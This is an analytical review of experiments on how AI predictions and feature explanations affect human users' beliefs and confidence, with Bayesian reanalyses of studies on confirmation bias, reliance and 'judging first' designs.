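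Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist a tempting first answer, made no significant difference to how much deceptive explanations affected people. People who said they knew more about a topic were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, since they asked people how much they knew but did not test their knowledge.

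### Persuaded, or confirmed

None of these results shows confirmation bias, because users can be persuaded of the AI's answer without having their own belief confirmed. Suppose 100 people see a 4 that the AI classifies as a 9, and 50 of them agree with the AI. With three similar 9s on the screen, 79 agree. The extra 29 may have read the digit as a 4 and changed their minds because of the examples. Or they may have read it as a 9 from the start, in which case the examples confirmed their belief and stopped them from looking again and changing their minds.

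Cau and colleagues suggest that people reading digits used the AI's advice to confirm correct first judgements and change wrong ones. But participants saw the prediction straight away and answered only once, so the experiment collected no first judgements. The loan study has the same limitation.

Participants' own readings seem to have mattered. They ranked the digit or review itself as more helpful than the prediction or the explanation. Of the 284 people who felt very confident about a hard review, 211 got it wrong. These 211 may have used the explanation to support a mistaken first impression, or ignored it.

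Danry and colleagues asked for a rating before the feedback, so they could have compared people who already leaned towards the AI's answer with people who leaned against it. Their published analysis averages over both groups, and they leave the role of prior beliefs to future work. They expect someone with strong convictions about an issue such as abortion would be harder to persuade.

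## Feature explanations and what users already believe

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tracked what users believed about each feature before and after they saw explanations. They ran one experiment with the general public and one with property professionals. In both, some participants saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw feature attributions. Everyone then worked without the AI again, so the researchers could see which changes lasted.

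### Lending money to strangers

In the first experiment, 607 people recruited online decided whether to trust strangers with money. Each investor had 10 units and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable he was. She could keep the 10 units or invest them with the borrower, who could either keep everything, leaving her with nothing, or make a repayment that left her with 20. The borrowers were real people who had made this choice in an earlier study. Investors did not learn the outcome of any decision until the end.

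Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI that predicted whether each borrower would repay. They then judged the first ten borrowers again without help, and nobody told them that these were the same people. While using the AI, one group also saw attributions from LIME, drawn as a coloured bar for each trait. Bauer and colleagues used participants' choices of borrowers to infer how much weight they gave each trait.

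Investors initially relied most on agreeableness, but the attributions gave it almost no importance. The attributions showed competitiveness counting strongly against repayment and patience counting strongly for it, which investors already believed, though less strongly. The table shows how the attributions changed the weight investors gave each trait, beyond any change among people who saw only predictions.

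| Trait | AI's attribution | Change while attributions were visible | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strongly against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strongly for repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −45% | Not significant |

Once the attribution bars were no longer shown, investors retained what they had learned from the attributions that matched their beliefs but returned to their old view of agreeableness. Predictions without attributions had no lasting effect on any trait. Bauer and colleagues liken this pattern to confirmation bias, but the attributions that agreed with investors also had long bars, while the one that disagreed had a short bar. People may simply find it easier to remember that something matters than that it doesn't.

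The attributions also made investors worse at the task. While the AI was helping, investors who saw attributions made the right decision 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for those who saw only predictions. The gap was about as large after the help ended. Much of the difference came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, investors with attributions overruled it 46.5 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as those without.

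These investors were probably counting competitiveness twice. The AI had already taken it into account when it predicted repayment, so a long bar against the borrower was no reason to reject the overall prediction. The bar also reinforced the belief that competitive borrowers are less likely to repay, which was nearly useless here because 77 per cent of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 80 per cent of the others. Someone who invested every time would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the AI.

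### Pricing apartments

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. The participants were 153 people from the German property industry, with almost 14 years' experience on average. They estimated the price per square metre of apartments that differed only in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party.

Participants first used sliders to state how many euros each of three attributes added to or took off an apartment's price, from −2,500 to +2,500, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then priced eight other apartments. One group had no help, another saw an AI's price predictions, and a third saw the predictions and the SHAP values in euros for each attribute. Finally, they returned to the first apartments and set the sliders again.

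Experts who saw attributions changed their sliders by €299 on average. The other two groups changed theirs by about €165, so seeing predictions alone made no difference. To measure how far the attributions pulled people's beliefs, Bauer and colleagues treated each new belief as a mixture:

$$\text{new belief} = a \times \text{old belief} + (1 - a) \times \text{attribution}$$

An expert with $a = 1$ ignores the AI, and one with $a = 0$ adopts its view completely. The researchers then estimated the weight on the old belief and the weight on the attribution separately, without forcing them to add up to 1. They counted an attribution as confirming if it had the same sign as the old belief, which happened about half the time. These are the weights that experts gave to the attributions:

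| Beliefs | Attribution had the opposite sign | Attribution had the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Overall, attributions had about 50 per cent more influence when they agreed with the expert than when they disagreed. For beliefs held with high confidence, they had three times as much. The right-hand column hardly changes with confidence, which suggests that confident experts resisted disagreement more than unsure experts did, rather than welcoming agreement more.

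This is the best evidence so far that feature attributions can contribute to confirmation bias, though it comes from only about 59 experts. The role of confidence is less certain than it looks in the table. The gap between the two columns was significant only for high-confidence beliefs, but it was not clearly different from the gap for low-confidence beliefs.

The experts also applied what they had learned where it did not belong. In a last task they priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, without any help. Bauer and colleagues had left Chemnitz out of the AI's training data and checked that other factors drive prices there. These were the average estimates in euros:

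| Earlier help | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,752 | 5,231 | 479 |
| Predictions | 5,141 | 4,600 | −541 |
| Predictions and attributions | 3,140 | 6,092 | 2,952 |

In the attributions for Frankfurt and Cologne, the gap between districts with many and few Green voters was about €1,265. Experts who had seen those attributions gave estimates with more than twice that gap in Chemnitz, where apartments are much cheaper. The larger gap came mainly from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. But each expert priced only one Chemnitz apartment, so the averages come from small groups, and the result for districts with many Green voters was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The attributions did not make the estimates significantly more or less accurate.

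### How two users can drift apart

Asymmetric updating means giving more weight to evidence that supports what you already believe than to equally strong evidence against it. It can move people's beliefs further apart even when they see the same explanations.

Suppose Ana thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that competitive people are bad at repaying loans, and Ben thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that they aren't. Both see the AI's explanations for two borrowers. In one, competitiveness counts against repayment, and in the other it counts in favour. If each attribution has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the direction it supports, the two cancel out, and neither Ana nor Ben should change their odds.

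Suppose Ana and Ben each give the attribution they dislike only half its proper weight of evidence. Halving the logarithm turns a ratio of 4 into 2. Ana multiplies her odds by 4 and divides them by 2, so she moves from 75 to 86 per cent (odds of 6 to 1). Ben does the reverse and moves from 25 to 14 per cent (odds of 1 to 6). The gap between them grows from 50 to 71 percentage points, although the evidence should not have changed it.

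Bauer and colleagues worry about this kind of drift among recruiters. If an AI occasionally counts being a woman against an applicant, recruiters who already hold that prejudice may become more confident in it, while their colleagues ignore the AI's attribution. The researchers' own estimates suggest a milder effect, at least when the attributions are consistent. Suppose one expert thinks a balcony adds €500, another thinks it subtracts €500, and both see an attribution of +€600. The average weight on an old belief was about 0.49, so the first expert ends at roughly +€530 and the second at −€60 (leaving out the regression's other terms). The gap between them narrows from €1,000 to about €590. Without the asymmetry it would have narrowed to about €490, so in this case the bias slows agreement but doesn't reverse it.

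### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) suggest why agreement might matter so much to users when the explanation is a saliency map, a heat map laid over an image. They propose that users begin by assuming the AI sees things as they do. When shown a map, users compare it with the one they would have drawn themselves for each possible answer, and infer that the AI probably chose the answer whose map looks most similar.

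Write $x$ for the image, $e$ for the map on the screen and $c$ for an answer that the AI might have given. The user's belief that the AI answered $c$ follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is what the user expected before seeing the map. The likelihood depends on how similar the map is to $e_c$, the map that people would draw to justify the answer $c$:

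$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big(-\lambda\,[1 - \text{sim}(e, e_c)]\big)$$

The similarity is 1 if both maps highlight the same areas in the same proportions and 0 if they share no highlighted area. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge.

One of the test images could be a toaster or a quill. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure the AI said "toaster", which is odds of 4 to 1. The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one she would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill. If $\lambda$ is 5 (an invented value, like the others), the likelihood ratio is $\exp(5 \times (0.3 - 0.8))$, or about 0.08. Her odds drop to about 1 to 3, and she concludes that the AI probably said "quill".

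Yang and colleagues tested the model on 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. One group guessed the AI's answer from the image alone, and another also saw the map. Separate groups outlined the areas they thought important for each answer. Without maps, people expected the AI to give the correct label 73 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that they projected their own judgement onto it. People who saw the maps guessed the AI's answer more accurately when the AI was wrong, by about 14 percentage points, and slightly less accurately when it was right.

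Across the images, the Spearman rank correlation between the model's predictions and people's actual success was .86, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images identically. The researchers had not planned this test in advance, and part of the fit must come from the starting expectations, which they took directly from the group without maps. But the full model predicted people's answers significantly better than those expectations alone, so the comparison of maps also contributes to the fit.

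The model describes how people work out what an AI answered, not whether they believe it. Applying the model to the property experts requires assuming that a user who recognizes her own reasoning in an explanation also takes the match as a sign that the AI is right. That seems plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

### When doubting a surprising explanation is reasonable

Doubting a strange explanation can be sensible. People easily recognize a toaster, so a heat map that highlights the wrong part of the picture is a good clue that the AI has made a mistake. If a strange attribution is also a good clue that a predicted apartment price is wrong, an expert may be right to discount it.

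Bauer and colleagues reject this defence. They argue that someone following Bayes' rule would give an attribution the same weight whether or not it agreed with her existing beliefs. This is correct if she knows how reliable the attributions are, but if she doesn't, a surprising attribution is also evidence that they are unreliable.

Suppose an expert believes that a balcony adds €500. She sees an 80 per cent chance that the AI's attribution is sound, meaning typically within about €200 of the truth, and a 20 per cent chance that it is worthless and could fall anywhere between −€2,500 and +€2,500. The table shows how far she should move from her belief towards the attribution under Bayes' rule, as a share of the distance between them.

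| How sure she is of €500 | Attribution of +€700 | Attribution of −€300 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure (typical error €200) | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Unsure (typical error €600) | 0.83 | 0.77 |

When she is sure, she should give the attribution that agrees with her almost three times as much weight as the −€300 one, which is so far from what she expects that it is probably worthless as evidence. When she is unsure, agreement should make little difference. The property experts showed much the same pattern, so we can't tell from their confidence whether they were biased, although Bauer and colleagues present the pattern as further evidence of bias.

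The researchers also repeated their analysis with a stricter definition, which counted an attribution as confirming only if it was close to the old belief. This doesn't resolve the objection, because a sensible expert should trust an attribution more when it is close to what they already believe.

A better test would look at how experts treat the AI's other attributions. An expert who honestly concludes from a strange balcony value that the AI is unreliable should also become more sceptical of what it reports about Green voters, even when she likes the answer. If she doubts only the value she dislikes, she is using unreliability as an excuse to reject it. Telling experts how accurate the attributions for each attribute had been in the past would also help, because they would then have less to infer from their own surprise.

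The objection is weaker for the investors. Reasonable doubt about the AI could explain why they went back to relying on agreeableness, but not why they gave the bar for competitiveness enough weight to overrule the AI's own prediction. Someone who distrusts an AI has no reason to trust one part of its explanation more than its conclusion. It is harder to say whether they trusted the bar because it matched what they already believed or because it was long.

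### Counsellors in six job centres

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, looked for the same effect in a field experiment at a European public employment agency between October 2019 and June 2020. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor saw an AI's assessment of whether the person's risk of being out of work for a year or more was low, medium or high. The counsellor kept or changed the assessment, then rated her confidence in the final version from 1 to 5. In three of the six job centres, counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as contributing most to the AI's assessment.

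The researchers did not ask counsellors what they believed. Instead, they looked for the features that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments and found seven, including age, a past spell of long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They then counted how many of these seven appeared among the six that SHAP selected. The average confidence ratings, calculated from the paper's regression, were:

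| What counsellors saw | None of the seven among SHAP's six | Four or more among SHAP's six |
|---|---|---|
| AI's assessment | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| AI's assessment and features | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues report a 0.28-point difference between the changes in the two rows and conclude that explanations matching what counsellors already believe make them more confident. The table suggests that most of this difference came from explanations that did not match, which lowered confidence by a quarter of a point. Matching explanations barely raised it, from 3.73 to 3.77. A counsellor may be right to feel less sure when told that an assessment depends on six things she would not have considered.

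Confidence did rise in one group of cases. Counsellors were more likely to set the risk higher than the AI had for people with certain characteristics, such as citizenship of a non-EU country or a ninth-grade education. When the explanation listed at least two such characteristics, seeing it made counsellors about 0.18 points more confident in their decision to raise the risk. The explanation may therefore have reassured counsellors who had just rejected the AI's assessment.

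It is hard to know how much of this is confirmation bias. The overlap counts only which features appeared, so an explanation that listed a person's age as lowering the risk would count as a match even if the counsellor thought that age raised it. The seven features also describe counsellors in general. The researchers found them in assessments that counsellors made after seeing the AI's, so some may reflect the AI's influence.

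The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears, because Wan and colleagues assigned explanations to whole job centres, six in all, but treated individual assessments as independent. They reply that the effect was larger where the difference in overlap was larger, and that ordinary differences between centres would not produce this pattern.

The study is relevant to discussions of biased decisions, but it found a difference in confidence and did not measure any effect on decisions. Wan and colleagues predict that this difference would lead to unfair allocation. In their example, two people have the same high risk, and the counsellor gives scarce help to the one whose assessment she feels surer about.

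### What wrong explanations leave behind

Users without firm beliefs have little to confirm, but an explanation can give them a false belief that they bring to the next case. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, which few people can do well. Participants classified six buildings alone, 12 with any help their group was given, and six more alone. One group had no help, and the other three saw an AI's answer, which was always correct. Of those three, one saw only the answer, one also saw a correct explanation, and one also saw an explanation that described features of the wrong style.

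Afterwards, everyone described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. Its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

| Group | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

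People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers, but not significantly worse than people who had no help. The first difference is some evidence of false knowledge. According to the paper's abstract, wrong explanations also harmed people's ability to do the task alone, but the results do not support this. The group with wrong explanations still improved, and its scores afterwards were not significantly lower than any other group's. It scored lower than the group with correct explanations, but the difference could be due to chance.

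Participants should have discounted the explanations here. They had read an accurate description of each style at the start and could open it again while working with the AI, so a careful reader could have noticed that the explanations conflicted with it. Participants mostly followed the AI's answer, but this does not show that they believed its reasons. Spitzer and colleagues also did not record what participants thought about the styles before the AI's help, so the experiment can't show whether wrong explanations have a more lasting effect when they fit an existing misconception.

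### Explanations that reversed a bias

In the experiments so far, explanations either pulled people towards the AI's view or left them where they were. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, found what looks like a push away from the AI's view. They analysed data from 294 people who played hiring managers choosing between two candidates at a time. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants made 20 choices alone, 20 with a supposed AI assistant and 20 more alone.

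The assistant was actually a simple rule that, whenever a man and a woman competed, recommended the man for half of the groups and the woman for the other half. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation that the recommendation would have changed if the rejected candidate had done better on a specific score where they were weaker. This was false because gender alone determined the recommendation. Participants followed the assistant about 70 per cent of the time, with or without explanations, and only eight of the 294 mentioned noticing any systematic bias.

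Kuhl and Bush then compared how often people chose men before and after working with the assistant. People who had seen only recommendations moved towards the gender the assistant favoured, while those who had also seen explanations moved towards the other gender. The difference was statistically significant (p = .003).

Reasonable doubt about the AI would not be enough to explain such a reversal, because someone who completely ignored the assistant would keep her old preferences rather than move away from the assistant. Kuhl and Bush suggest that people may have felt reactance, the urge to push back against pressure, or unconsciously sensed the bias and overcorrected. They did not test either explanation.

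The reversal may also not be real. To separate bias from merit, the researchers counted only pairs in which both candidates had the same total score, and only 130 people saw such pairs both before and after. Judging by how widely the scores varied, most of them probably saw only one or two such pairs in each phase. A single changed choice could therefore make someone who seemed to favour men seem to favour women.

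The result also does not show how explanations affect people who already share the AI's bias. The researchers recorded each person's choices before the assistant appeared, but their analysis averages over those who had favoured men and those who had favoured women. Managers who already preferred men might have found the explanations convincing while others rejected them, and the average would not show this difference.

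## Judging first, then hearing the AI agree or disagree

Many designers ask users to record their own answer before the AI reveals its answer, so that they can't copy it. Most of the clinicians who tried Wang and colleagues' tool did this without being told to, and the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy passes on a professional work group's advice that psychologists reason independently before consulting AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 had participants answer first. But a user who has committed to an answer has a hypothesis to defend, so she may welcome an AI that agrees and look for reasons to dismiss one that doesn't.

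### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

In two versions of the system the suggestion appeared immediately. The other three used "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for measures that interrupt quick, automatic decisions. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. All five versions explained each suggested replacement by its carbohydrate saving and its similarity in flavour, so the experiment cannot show what the explanations contributed. On the meals where the AI was wrong,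 participants chose the ingredient to remove as follows:

| Version | Right ingredient | AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people who had no AI still did much better on these meals. Across all the meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57 per cent, against 56 for immediate suggestions), so if it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent on the meals where the AI was right, though this is a rough estimate from rounded figures. People may have followed the AI less often without getting much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

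The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that committing to an answer helped more than waiting 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly helped people with a high need for cognition on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, but it did not significantly help people with a low need for cognition.

Buçinca and colleagues expected that users who had to wait would form a hypothesis in the meantime, then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. This makes users think, but it can also start confirmation bias if they look only for support. The study did not separate people whose own answer matched the AI's from people whose answer did not, so its results cannot show whether confirmation bias occurred.

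### What an unbiased user would do

To recognize bias after a first answer, one needs to know how an unbiased user would respond. Suppose a user is 70 per cent sure of one of two answers. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time then gives its answer, and its errors are independent of hers. The AI is four times as likely to choose her answer if she is right as if she is wrong, so agreement multiplies her odds by 4 and disagreement divides them by 4:

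$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 4 = \frac{28}{3} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.7}{0.3} \div 4 = \frac{7}{12}$$

Agreement should raise her confidence to about 90 per cent. Disagreement should lower her confidence in her first answer to about 37 per cent, so she should switch, and she should then be 63 per cent sure of the AI's answer. The result depends on how sure she was to begin with:

| Sure of first answer | If the AI agrees | If the AI disagrees |
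|---|---|---|
| 55% | Keep it, 83% sure | Switch, 77% sure of the new answer |
| 70% | Keep it, 90% sure | Switch, 63% sure of the new answer |
| 90% | Keep it, 97% sure | Keep it, 69% sure |

An unbiased user will therefore switch more often after disagreement and grow more confident after agreement, so neither is a sign of confirmation bias. Her stated confidence also doesn't have to rise and fall by equal amounts. The user who starts at 70 per cent gains 20 points if the AI agrees. If it disagrees, her belief in her original answer falls by 33 points, but her stated confidence falls by only 7 because she has switched and is now reporting her confidence in a different answer.

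Bias would show up as asymmetric updating. For instance, a person's confidence in her answer might rise from 70 to 90 per cent when the AI agrees but fall only to 60 when it disagrees. To detect this, researchers have to ask how confident she is in her original answer both times, and know how accurate she thinks the AI is.

### Radiologists who went first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists doing a task close to their normal job. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessments alongside the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own assessments before seeing the AI's, and could then change them. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and marked it with a red triangle if the score was at least 60 per cent, but gave no explanations.

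The radiologists who judged first were less influenced by the triangles. A score of 59 per cent is nearly the same evidence as a score of 60, but only the second gets a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI immediately, the share reporting a finding rose from 20 per cent just below the threshold to 48 per cent just above it. Among those who judged first, it rose from 25 to 40 per cent. They were no more accurate overall (90 per cent, against 91 for those who saw the AI immediately), because they also followed the AI less when it was right. The AI alone was 94 per cent accurate.

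Once they had judged, the radiologists rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 assessments, including about 5 per cent of those where they had disagreed with the AI. This looks stubborn, but the published error rates allow a test. About 7 per cent of the findings were really present. The AI missed 18 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the absent ones, while the radiologists who judged first missed 17 per cent and wrongly reported 9. (These are their final error rates, but so few assessments changed that the first ones must have been similar.) If the errors were independent, the chance that a finding was present was:

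| Radiologist's first call | Before the AI | AI flags it | AI does not flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 41% | 90% | 12% |
| Absent | 1% | 16% | 0.3% |

When the AI flagged a finding that a radiologist had called absent, the finding was still probably absent, so radiologists were usually right not to add it. They added 47 of roughly 450 such findings, or 10 per cent. Keeping a finding that they had reported and the AI had not flagged was harder to defend, because it had only a 12 per cent chance of being present. Yet radiologists withdrew just 18 of roughly 770 such findings, or 2 per cent, so they changed their minds less often where they had more reason to.

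This may be confirmation bias, but the screen's design could also have caused it. Flags appeared as red triangles, but when the AI rated a reported finding as unlikely, the only sign was a low score beside it. A radiologist might also report a finding with a 12 per cent chance of being real if missing it would be worse than a false alarm. The "truth" was a majority vote of other radiologists on images chosen because radiologists disagreed about them, so some findings that the majority judged absent may have been real.

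Fogliato and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people dislike reopening finished work. The radiologists often spent little time on the AI's assessments, and those who judged first called the AI useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. Those who judged first also seemed less inclined to ask a colleague about findings they had reported but the AI had not flagged. They wanted a second opinion on 6 per cent of these, compared with 11 per cent in the other group, though this difference is uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

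### Psychologists who trusted an AI that agreed

In the veterinary study, whether the AI agreed with participants depended on its predictions. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied agreement directly in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*. Mental-health professionals and psychology students made a first diagnosis from a written case, then saw a triage recommendation from a mock AI. The researchers do not mention explanations in their abstract. Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to accept it when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when it differed.

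Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but an unbiased psychologist should also trust a recommendation more when it matches her own diagnosis. If she is 70 per cent sure and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a matching recommendation has a 90 per cent chance of being right and a contradicting one has a 63 per cent chance. If she is an expert and 90 per cent sure, a contradicting recommendation has only a 31 per cent chance of being right, so experts should be more sceptical. That scepticism would be a mistake if the people who claimed expertise did not have it.

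Health Education England's guidance for the National Health Service describes confirmation bias as accepting AI-derived information "uncritically" when it agrees with a clinician's intuition. It uses a separate term, "rejection bias", for dismissing contrary advice without due consideration. Both definitions depend on how critically the clinician thought, which acceptance rates alone do not measure.

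### Self-diagnosis with two voices

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, gave 81 people, mostly under 35, eight short descriptions of patients. For each one, participants chose the most likely of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice, presented as an AI's, then recommended a diagnosis, and participants chose and rated again. The voice agreed with each person on four cases and contradicted them on the other four. It sounded human, with breaths and hesitations, in half of the cases, and flat and mechanical in the other half.

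| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The type of voice made no detectable difference, although participants found the human-sounding one warmer and more trustworthy.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that the switching could be deference to the AI. They base their case for confirmation bias on the other two rows, arguing that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as she gains after agreement. But as the 70 per cent user shows, this is wrong when some people have switched. The average change of −0.09 after contradiction combines people who kept their diagnosis and lost 0.36 points of confidence with people who switched and were 0.24 points surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old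 one. A gain after switching can also be reasonable. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and there are two possible answers, anyone who starts less than 67 per cent sure should end up surer after switching. The difference in time is no better evidence, because someone who has just heard the AI agree has little left to decide.

The results for people who kept their diagnosis are harder to explain. A user who is sure enough to overrule the AI should lose more from disagreement than she gains from agreement, as in the 90 per cent row of the benchmark table. But these participants lost about a third of a point from disagreement, while agreement added nearly a whole point on average. The gap remained when the researchers compared only the cases where people kept their first diagnosis.

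This suggests bias but doesn't prove it. Some of the people who kept their diagnosis may have had little trust in the AI, which would have been a good reason to lose little confidence when it disagreed. But then they should also have gained little confidence when it agreed. This could be checked, because everyone received both kinds of recommendation and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues have published their data.

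In an earlier experiment by Andreas Kappes and colleagues, participants could change how much they had wagered on a judgement after seeing a partner's opinion. They took account of how strong the opinion was when it agreed with them, but not when it disagreed. An unbiased person would have treated strong disagreement as stronger evidence than weak disagreement.

Every recommendation in the voice experiment came with an explanation of two or three sentences, for example that the symptoms began directly after a large meal. Participants had already read about the meal, so those who had chosen the diagnosis because of it may have counted it twice, first as their own reason and then as the AI's. The experiment didn't test recommendations without explanations, so it cannot show whether this double counting made them more confident.

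### Made-up explanations of Eurovision songs

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, compared advice with and without explanations. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, heard 20 seconds of each and guessed whether it had come first or last. They then saw the guesses of an AI, supposedly trained on artist names, countries and lyrics, and could change their own. Half of the participants also saw a "bogus" explanation for each of the AI's guesses. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the guess as if it were based on that line.

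When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 8 per cent of the time on average, with or without the explanation. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and nobody pointed out that some mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about. Participants switched so rarely that any effect of the explanations would have been hard to detect, so the result does not mean that bogus explanations are harmless. Spillner and colleagues also did not ask how confident people were, so they could have missed an increase in confidence when an explanation agreed with someone's guess.

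Spillner and colleagues wonder whether answering first made people attached to their choices, but they can't tell because no group saw the AI's advice first. Sticking with a first answer was also sensible here. Participants were right about two-thirds of the time on their own, while the AI was right only half the time. With two possible answers, its advice therefore carried no information about which was correct. Participants did not know this, but they knew that they, unlike the AI, had heard the music.

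### When both are wrong

The user's and the AI's mistakes are often correlated, but the benchmark assumed they were independent. A blurred X-ray can mislead both, and an AI trained on doctors' labels can learn the doctors' mistakes. Spillner and colleagues mention an experiment in which explanations and confidence scores did not improve decisions because people and the AI made mistakes on the same cases.

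Take 100 cases in which the user is right 70 times and the AI 80 times. The columns differ only in how far their mistakes coincide:

| | Independent mistakes | Many shared | As many shared as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 | 70 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 15 | 10 |
| Only the user right | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Chance the user is right if they agree | 90% | 81% | 78% |
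| Chance the user is right if they disagree | 37% | 25% | 0% |

The more often the user and the AI make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that she is right, and the stronger their disagreement is as evidence that she is wrong. In the middle column, a user who treats the AI as independent will be 90 per cent sure of her answer when the AI agrees, but only 81 per cent of those answers will be right. She would make this error about anyone's answer, even if she didn't favour her own hypothesis. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study of what Ilan Yaniv and colleagues call spurious consensus, in which people placed confidence in opinions that agreed only because they were redundant.

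False confirmation occurs when an AI wrongly supports a mistake the user has already made. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, argue that such errors are very hard for doctors to detect. They were responding to a debate about whether an AI can replace a second doctor. One side would accept the AI's opinion unless it differed significantly from the first doctor's, while the other wanted a second human opinion in either case. Under the first policy, nobody would review cases in which the doctor and the AI made the same mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that doctors decide before consulting the AI, and that the system remind them that a matching answer can be wrong.

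The reminder matters because judging first does little to prevent false confirmation. It could even make false confirmation worse, if a doctor is more attached to a diagnosis she has already entered. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study of pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's estimate repeated a pathologist's mistake, it reinforced the mistake. Time pressure weakened this effect, which doesn't fit well with the idea that slowing people down protects them.

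Many experiments would not detect the problem because of how they score reliance. Ten of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a pair of measures called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The first is how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and the second is how often people who were right resist wrong advice. Both measures exclude cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, so they leave out a user who is wrong and becomes certain when the AI agrees. Buçinca and colleagues' measure of over-reliance does count her, but it doesn't distinguish her from someone who gave up the right answer because of the AI.

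The table of shared mistakes also shows how much judging first can protect a user. If mistakes are independent, the AI is wrong in 20 cases. In 14 of them the user is right, and having her own answer on record gives her a chance to resist the AI's. In the other six she is wrong too, and the AI confirms her answer. If many mistakes are shared, judging first could help in only five cases and can't help in the other 15. Holding on to a first answer can also do harm, because in 24 cases (15 with shared mistakes) the AI is right and she should change her answer.

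A hospital that asks doctors to judge first could therefore have a second doctor, who has seen neither answer, review some of the cases where the first doctor and the AI agree. That would at least show how often they are both wrong. To help the first doctor while she is still deciding, the system would have to show her the evidence against her answer, even when the AI agrees with her.

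## Showing evidence for and against each hypothesis

A tool can show a doctor the evidence against her answer without first deciding whether it agrees with her. Miller calls this approach "evaluative AI" and explains it with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster tells you the right decision, even when unsure of it, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives the points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but rarely offers an opinion. When Miller described both friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 listeners preferred Bluster. But they were choosing between descriptions, and people with a real decision to make may care more about getting a quick answer.

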